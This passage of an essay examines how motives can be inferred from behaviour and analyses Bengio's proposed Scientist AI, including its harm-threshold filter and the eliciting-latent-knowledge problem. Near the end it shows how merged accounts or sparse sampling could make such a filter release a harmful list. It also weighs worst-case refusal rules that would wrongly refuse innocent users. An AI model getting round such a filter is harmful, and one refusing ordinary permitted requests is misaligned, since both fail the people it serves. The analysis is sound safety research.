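The choices depend only on the product of *a* and *v*, but the times also depend on their ratio. In the umbrella model, 2*a* corresponds to *b*, and *v* to the difference in value. Reading 1 then has *a* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, and predicts an average time of 0.23 seconds. Reading 3, in which the person cares half as much but chooses twice as consistently, has *a* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, and predicts 0.92 seconds. Measuring the times can therefore distinguish these two readings, even though they predict the same choices.

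Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that if people decide faster when their preference is stronger, response times can reveal which option they prefer without any assumption about the shape of the noise.

These methods still need an assumption about how decision time relates to preference. An observer who assumes the same relationship for everybody will mistake a slow thinker for someone with a weak preference. If the evidence drifts towards whichever option the person likes less, decision times are the same as in the ordinary account, so readings 1 and 4 both predict 0.23 seconds.

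### Alice's poker hand

Evidence about what happens inside a person may still require interpretation. In Armstrong and Mindermann's earlier poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by losing. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings. Bob could hold any of 990 hands, and only the other two tens would beat her, so going by the cards alone she has a 99.9% chance of winning.

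The algorithm for money has Alice call when the cards favour her, and the algorithm for love has her call when Bob's manner suggests that she will lose. Suppose Bob's confident manner suggests that Alice has a 20% chance of winning, and a nervous manner would suggest 80%.

| Alice's cards | Bob's manner | Algorithm for money | Algorithm for love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Confident | Call | Call |
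| Strong | Nervous | Call | Fold |
| Weak | Confident | Fold | Call |
| Weak | Nervous | Fold | Fold |

An outsider can't tell from a single call in the top row which algorithm Alice is using. Someone who could read her program would know which one it was and whether she expected to win. Watching more hands would also eventually distinguish the two programs. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who infer Alice's motives from her other hands are already making many normative assumptions about her.

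Without its author's variable names, the program only compares a number with one half and sends one of two signals. A reader still has to interpret that number and assume that Alice calls in order to win. The same program would also run in someone who wanted to lose to Bob, correctly expected to win, and always picked the wrong action. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, so the earlier reversal still applies even when every step of the calculation is visible.

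### Brain data

Neuroscientists have found a brain signal that may represent value. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tends to rise with how much people value what they are offered. But researchers identified this signal by looking for activity that rises with the value implied by people's choices or by what they say they would pay. If people pursued what they disliked, researchers using the same method would have found a signal for dislike and labelled it value.

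Brain data can rule out some mechanisms that fit behaviour. A recording could show whether someone imagines the rain before reaching for their umbrella or reaches for it out of habit, which would help predict what they will do after moving to a dry city.

They can also show that "wanting" is more than one thing. Berridge and Robinson reported in 1998 that rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but still lick their lips as other rats do when sugar touches their tongues. Berridge and Robinson concluded that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting something and for liking it. If the person at the doughnut shop strongly wants doughnuts but likes them little, a complete recording would show both, but their friend would still have to decide whether to serve the wanting or the liking.

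## What a world model of human data can report about people's goals

A system that learns about people from written records faces the same ambiguity as the friend outside the doughnut shop, but it usually can't question the writers or watch them in new situations. The Scientist AI is a proposed system of this kind, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work on it at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded for that purpose. If the finished system were asked what a writer wanted, its answer would come partly from the records and partly from its prior.

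### How the Scientist AI would explain text

Ordinary language models learn to predict what a person would write next. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues propose training a system to estimate whether statements are true. Before training, *contextualization* sorts the raw text into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems become factual observations. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records that a particular source made a claim at a particular time and place. For example, the record that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim in 2025 is true even though the claim is false.

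A neural network called the *Predictor* then learns to give the probability that a statement is true, given some context. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset and a broad prior, such as one that favours short descriptions. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes latent statements that might help answer the question. The Predictor gives probabilities to these too, and the system can average its answer over them.

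Whenever a source asserts X, the Explainer must include the latent statement "X is true" among the possible explanations. Otherwise, the Predictor might learn only how often people assert X. The rule forces it to estimate separately whether X is true, so it can attribute a popular falsehood to the beliefs of the group that repeats it.

Ordinary program code controls which of the Predictor's answers are released. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the system returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this with a question about making a toxin.

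So far this is a design. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements that contextualization must meet but don't provide a finished algorithm.

### A question about a columnist

Suppose a city lends out free umbrellas. A newspaper columnist writes ten articles urging the city not to charge deposits, and the city takes the advice. Nine in ten umbrellas never come back, and the scheme closes. The columnist may have been sincerely mistaken, or may have wanted the scheme to fail. A user asks the Scientist AI for the probability that "the columnist wanted the umbrella scheme to fail".

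The dataset records the ten articles as communication acts and the city's count of returned umbrellas as a factual observation. The count makes the compulsory latent statement, "the scheme needs no deposits", very improbable. This is strong evidence that the columnist was wrong, but it doesn't show whether they believed what they wrote.

The Explainer does not have to propose a motive unless a source asserts one, for instance if the columnist writes "I want this scheme to work" or a rival newspaper accuses them of sabotage. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) mentions intentions only as possible further causes of what somebody wrote.

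The table lists five accounts of the columnist and gives each an invented prior. The two perverse characters do the opposite of what would serve their wishes. The first four accounts predict that the columnist argues against deposits in 90% of articles, and the fifth predicts 10%.

| Account | Wants the scheme to | Thinks deposits are | Prior | After ten articles | After an email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
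| Sincere supporter | Succeed | Unnecessary | 0.441 | 0.882 | 0.042 |
| Saboteur | Fail | Necessary | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.938 |
| Perverse opponent | Fail | Unnecessary | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Perverse supporter | Succeed | Necessary | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| Informed supporter | Succeed | Necessary | 0.500 | About 0 | About 0 |
| *Probability of wanting failure* | | | *0.058* | *0.116* | *0.939* |

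The articles rule out the informed supporter and leave the relative probabilities of the other four accounts unchanged. The probability that the columnist wanted failure doubles from 5.8% to 11.6%, although the articles fit a sincere supporter exactly as well as a saboteur.

The Explainer could help the system reach this figure by proposing the latent statement "the columnist thought deposits were necessary". Given the articles, this statement has probability 0.10. The probability that the columnist wanted failure is 0.98 if the statement is true and 0.02 if it is false, so the overall probability is 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.116.

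Suppose the dataset also contains an email in which the columnist tells a friend that the scheme won't last a month without deposits. If somebody who believed this would have a 20% chance of writing such an email, and somebody who didn't would have a 0.1% chance, the probability that the columnist wanted the scheme to fail rises to 94%. So a world model with varied records can sometimes distinguish a lie from a mistake.

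As with the person asked repeatedly about the rain, more emails of the same sort could raise the figure only to a limit set by the prior, here 98%. The records determine what the columnist argues for, whether deposits were needed and, once the email is found, most of what the columnist believed. The prior alone determines how probability is divided among the first four accounts before the email is found, and it still determines the odds of 49 to 1 against perversity afterwards.

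### What the accuracy claims cover

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated and free of strategy. An honest answer matches the posterior, which can be wrong if the prior is bad or there is too little data. In the example, 11.6% is the honest answer before the email, whatever the columnist wanted.

They list agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things nobody can observe, and accept that a system can generally do no better than infer their probability. Their requirement that the data be informative is consistent with this. A growing dataset must eventually reveal as much about the true causal model as observable variables can, but those variables may not distinguish a sincere supporter from a perverse opponent. They also acknowledge that some causal models will remain indistinguishable, such as one in which a mass in kilograms determines the mass in pounds and one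 in which the reverse is true. That ambiguity is harmless because few people would ask which model is right, but people do ask what columnists want.

For uncertain statements, the paper makes a more careful claim about intervals. For example, "The posterior probability that the columnist wanted failure lies between 0.10 and 0.13" is a mathematical statement, and the dataset and prior determine whether it is true. If the Predictor returns 0.116 with an error of at most 0.01, the statement is true. With enough computing power, the system could place the probability in a very narrow interval.

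The width of this interval measures how well the network approximates the posterior, not how well the records reveal the motive. A second system whose prior swapped the weights of the sincere supporter and the saboteur, and also swapped those of the two perverse characters, would return 88.4% from the same articles with an equally narrow interval. Both systems would report their own posteriors correctly.

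In his 2025 talk, Bengio describes a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on whether a probability is close enough to 1 or 0. He argues that such a system might withhold something, but people could trust it whenever it was confident. With a cut-off of 95%, the classifier would answer "unknown" about the columnist after the articles alone, and "true" after a few more revealing emails. A user could trust the "true" as a report of the posterior, but the classifier would reach the cut-off only because the prior makes perverse people rare. The emails don't test that assumption, though it is reasonable.

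Another limit is that some claims about what a person wants may have no definite truth value. Contextualization turns "Red is the best color" into a claim about what the speaker said or prefers, and Bengio and colleagues treat "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" as definitely true or false. That works for colours, but it is less clear for a person who buys a doughnut every day and sincerely regrets it, because there may be no fact about which attitude reflects what they really want. Bengio and colleagues limit their guarantees to claims that have a definite truth value. When the wording is ambiguous, the Predictor should spread its probability over the possible meanings.

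### Whether compression favours true motives

The design depends on an assumption that Bengio and colleagues call *factual latent dominance*. With enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior should usually explain what people say by facts about the world. They give three arguments for this. First, facts are usually among the causes of what people say, so a model that includes them makes the recorded statements more probable. Second, a single fact can explain many sources at once. Third, facts constrain each other, whereas it can be true both that one person said something and that another person denied it. Bengio and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test in a working system.

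Motives pass the first test, since what the columnist wanted helped to cause the articles. They do less well on the second, because the columnist's motive explains only what one person did, whereas the loss of the umbrellas explains reports by dozens of journalists, a shortfall in the city's budget and a rush at the umbrella shops. A goal still saves space if it accounts for that person's articles, votes and donations together, and a general psychology saves more because it covers everyone. Motives do badly on the third test, because one resident's hopes for the scheme hardly constrain another's.

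Compression therefore somewhat favours including goals. It may also count against models that reverse people's likes and dislikes, because the latent statements here are English sentences, whereas the earlier results on simplicity concerned unlabelled reward functions. Bengio and colleagues expect each sentence's connections to paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements to anchor its meaning. A causal model in which everybody wants the opposite of what they pursue would have to treat nearly every ordinary use of the word "want" as false, and would arguably be misusing the word. A model that reverses only the columnist's likes and dislikes has to add an exception to the psychology it uses for everyone else. Odds of 49 to 1 correspond to an exception that takes about 5.6 bits to describe.

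But anchoring a word in how people use it creates a different difficulty, because the sentence "the columnist wanted the scheme to fail" could come to stand for either the columnist's actual motive or the motive readers would attribute to them. Measurements separate the truth about the Earth's shape from what people say about it, but there are no such measurements for motives. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives "what people actually want" as an example of a topic on which there are usually only communication acts.

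This is a case of *eliciting latent knowledge*, a problem Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised in 2021. A network that learns from human statements may answer questions with what a human would say, even if it has better information. Bengio and colleagues reply that an incorrectly interpreted latent statement should fit badly somewhere in a large and varied dataset, and should therefore increase the description length. This argument works for the columnist's email, which contradicts what most readers assumed, but not when every record fits the actual motive and the attributed one equally well, because the wrong interpretation then adds no length.

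Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves the problem. When asked after his talk what might prove hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of the latent statements would drift. He suggested checking them against the meanings an ordinary language model would give them. That check could catch a system that confuses "deposit" with "fee", but not one that reports attributed motives in place of actual ones, because an ordinary language model also learned about motives from what people say.

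Critics of the proposal have also argued that nobody can work out causes from passive records without making causal assumptions or running experiments. The records can include other people's experiments, which partly answers this objection. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the training data could contain sequences of what various agents did and what followed. Such sequences would help predict what the columnist does next, but as with the umbrella, no experiment on behaviour would distinguish the sincere supporter from the perverse opponent.

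### How language models explain people's choices

A system that learns about motives from how people describe one another may also learn their mistakes. In 2017, Alan Jern and colleagues found that people interpreting someone else's choices treat that person as almost perfectly rational. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025, first posted in 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested whether language models do the same.

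In Liu and colleagues' first task, the models predicted which of two gambles a person would take, for example $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The task used 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. The second task repeated Jern's experiment, in which an observer ranks 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each suggests that the person choosing likes one particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of a bag with two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer.

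The table shows correlations for GPT-4o, one of the five models tested. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement.

| Comparison | GPT-4o, immediate answer | GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of gamble, with the higher average payout | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Predicted gambles, with people's actual choices | 0.48 | 0.61 | – |
| Ranking of the 47 choices, with a rational model | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
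| Ranking of the 47 choices, with people's ranking | 0.65 | 0.97 | – |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payout, though people often don't. But it interpreted other people's choices almost exactly as human observers did. The agreement was weaker when the bags contained electric shocks instead of sweets, at 0.87 with people and 0.74 with the best rational model. Oddly, when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to what humans do.

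The first task doesn't quite measure rationality. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 60% chance of $10 gives up a dollar on average, but they may simply dislike risk, which is a preference. The finding is therefore that GPT-4o predicted that people would be indifferent to risk and choose consistently. We can't tell from choices alone whether people's departures from that pattern are preferences or errors.

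Newer studies mostly examine how models make their own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models follow expected-utility theory more closely when they reason before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) estimated risk attitude, probability weighting and choice consistency for several models and for people. The advanced reasoning models were close to a rational chooser who is indifferent to risk. GPT-5.1 scored 0.87 for risk attitude and 0.81 for probability weighting, where 1 is the rational value, and its choices were almost free of noise.

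Other results are more mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger or more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, a 2025 study of a gambling task, every language model distorted probabilities more than people did. Some models were more cautious than people and others more reckless. The survey *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) places models' behaviour at various points between human biases and economic rationality.

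A closer test of how models represent people is to have them play the participants in an experiment. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) did this with published studies of business decisions and found that the simulated participants were, on average, nearer to the best decisions than the real ones. This pattern did not hold throughout one forecasting experiment. Forecasters should ignore the latest change in a stable series (a reaction of 0) and follow most of it in an unstable one (0.94). People's reactions were 0.59 and 0.89 respectively. Every model reacted less than people did, which put it closer to the best reaction in the stable series but further from it in the unstable one.

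*Position* (August 2026), which calls for behavioural tests of AI systems, still lists over-assuming rationality among the known limitations of language models, but it cites Liu and colleagues as its evidence. The newer studies of models' own choices don't show how a 2026 model would interpret someone else's choices, because a model could choose perfectly and still recognise that people don't.

Training can make a model cite human failings. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a small model on the same collection of gambles and listed dozens of mechanisms that appeared in its reasoning, including the gambling fallacy, variety seeking, anchoring and the psychological value of money. Some of these are mistakes and others are tastes. A model can learn which of them help to predict a choice without learning which ones the person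 would want to be rid of.

These findings matter for the Scientist AI even though the full design rules out starting from an existing language model. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early versions would adapt existing models, losing the mathematical guarantees, and that a version trained from scratch would use the same raw text. Assuming that people act rationally would at least make the perverse accounts of the columnist improbable. It wouldn't distinguish the sincere supporter from the saboteur, because both act rationally on their beliefs. To conclude that the columnist was a saboteur, the system would also have to assume that the columnist knew the umbrellas would vanish.

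### Separate agents or one merged description

In the paper's formal framework, the posterior has to include all the incompatible columnists. Bengio and colleagues require a prior that gives every causal model some probability, so any model that fits the articles keeps a nonzero probability. That probability may be tiny, as it is for the perverse characters here.

Keeping four accounts that predict the same articles may be wasteful. A system could leave goals out and use a single description instead, "argues against deposits in 90% of articles". That description is shorter for one writer on one subject, but it becomes less attractive as the system also has to predict the columnist's votes, donations and writing on other subjects. A realistic system would probably use goals for some people and habits for others.

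In the framework, every causal model has to specify what determines each statement in the language, including "the columnist wanted the scheme to fail". Even without a goal, a model that explains the articles by habit must therefore assign that statement a probability, though the statement affects nothing else. Suppose half of the posterior goes to such a model, which gives the statement a probability of 0.5, and the other half stays with the accounts in the table. The reported probability after ten articles is then 0.5 × 0.116 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.308, or 31% instead of 12%, while the forecast for the next article is still 90%.

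A neural network might merge the accounts without anyone choosing this. It would still return a number for the columnist's goal, but errors in its forecasts would do little to correct that number, because the forecasts are right whichever account is true. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the exact posterior minimises, for every question in a specified family. Such an objective would also have to correct the network's answers about goals, including the part that comes entirely from the prior.

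One defence of merging is the view, mentioned earlier, that people want whatever they reliably act to bring about. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* similarly gives the classical definition of a rational agent as something that acts as though it has beliefs and preferences. On this view, the sincere supporter and the perverse opponent are two descriptions of the same person, so merging them loses nothing. The defence doesn't cover the sincere supporter and the saboteur, who would behave differently given the chance to damage the next scheme.

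The choice also affects calibration. If the system keeps the accounts separate, its 11.6% is calibrated when about that share of columnists in similar cases wanted failure. People could check this only in cases where a confession or private letter was later found, and those cases probably overrepresent saboteurs. If the system merges the accounts, its forecasts of articles can be perfectly calibrated while its figure for the motive is arbitrary.

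The system would not necessarily abstain either. The Predictor always returns a number, and the surrounding code withholds it only because of predicted harm. Bengio's three-way classifier would return "unknown" for both 12% and 31%, but it would also return "unknown" for a coin toss that nobody has looked at yet. The system could warn users that the articles can't settle a motive by reporting the range of its answers over many priors, as Giacomini and Kitagawa do. The range would be wide for the motive and narrow for the next article.

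### Harm estimates that depend on intentions

Suppose the city opens a second scheme with locked umbrella stands before anyone finds the email. The columnist asks an AI assistant for a list of the stands with faulty locks, and the Scientist AI must judge whether the assistant should provide it. Without the list, the chance that somebody empties the stands is 1%. With it, the chance is 60% if the columnist behaves like a saboteur and still 1% otherwise.

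The saboteur and the perverse supporter would both use the list to do damage, and together they have a probability of 0.10. The estimated risk is therefore 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 6.9%. The design measures the increase in log-odds, which here is about 2.0. With a threshold of 1, the system would block the list.

The reversal does not change this estimate. If the prior moved all the weight from the perverse characters to the ordinary characters who behave the same way, the risk would still be 6.9%, because it depends on whether the columnist would strip the stands, not on whether they would be glad to have done so. The sign matters when the harm is frustrating somebody's wishes, as it might be if the assistant offered to help the columnist save the scheme.

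A merged description is more dangerous. A system that has reduced the columnist to "a supporter of free umbrellas who dislikes deposits" would estimate the risk at 1%, find no increase and release the list. Merging two accounts is safe only if they agree about both the records and the harm in question. Averaging over a few samples can cause the same failure. If the system draws 20 samples of what the columnist believed about deposits, about 12% of the time none of them will include the belief that deposits were necessary, and the estimate will fall to about 1%.

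Bengio and colleagues say that when the evidence supports a hidden strategic actor, the possibility must count towards the harm estimate. It is hard to say how much it should count when the evidence supports an innocent explanation equally well. If the prior probability that a person behaves like a saboteur had been one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the log-odds would have risen by only 0.06, and the system would have released the list. The Predictor would not have made an error. The paper's safety theorem concerns Predictors that depart from the posterior in dangerous ways, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the posterior itself captures the relevant hazards.

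In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio argues that uncertainty will make the system cautious. If a description of a harm has several possible meanings, the probabilities move away from 0 and 1, and the system will probably reject the request. This argument holds when a dangerous reading has a substantial probability, such as the 10% for the saboteur, but not when its probability is one in a thousand.

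The designers could instead have the system act on the worst account that is still plausible, as the cautious rules discussed earlier would. It would then put the risk at 60% and refuse the list to every columnist who had written such articles, including the nine in ten who meant no harm. Evidence about what the columnist believed, such as the email, would reduce wrongful refusals. The designers wouldn't need to find out whether the columnist was perverse, because that would not change what happened to the umbrellas.
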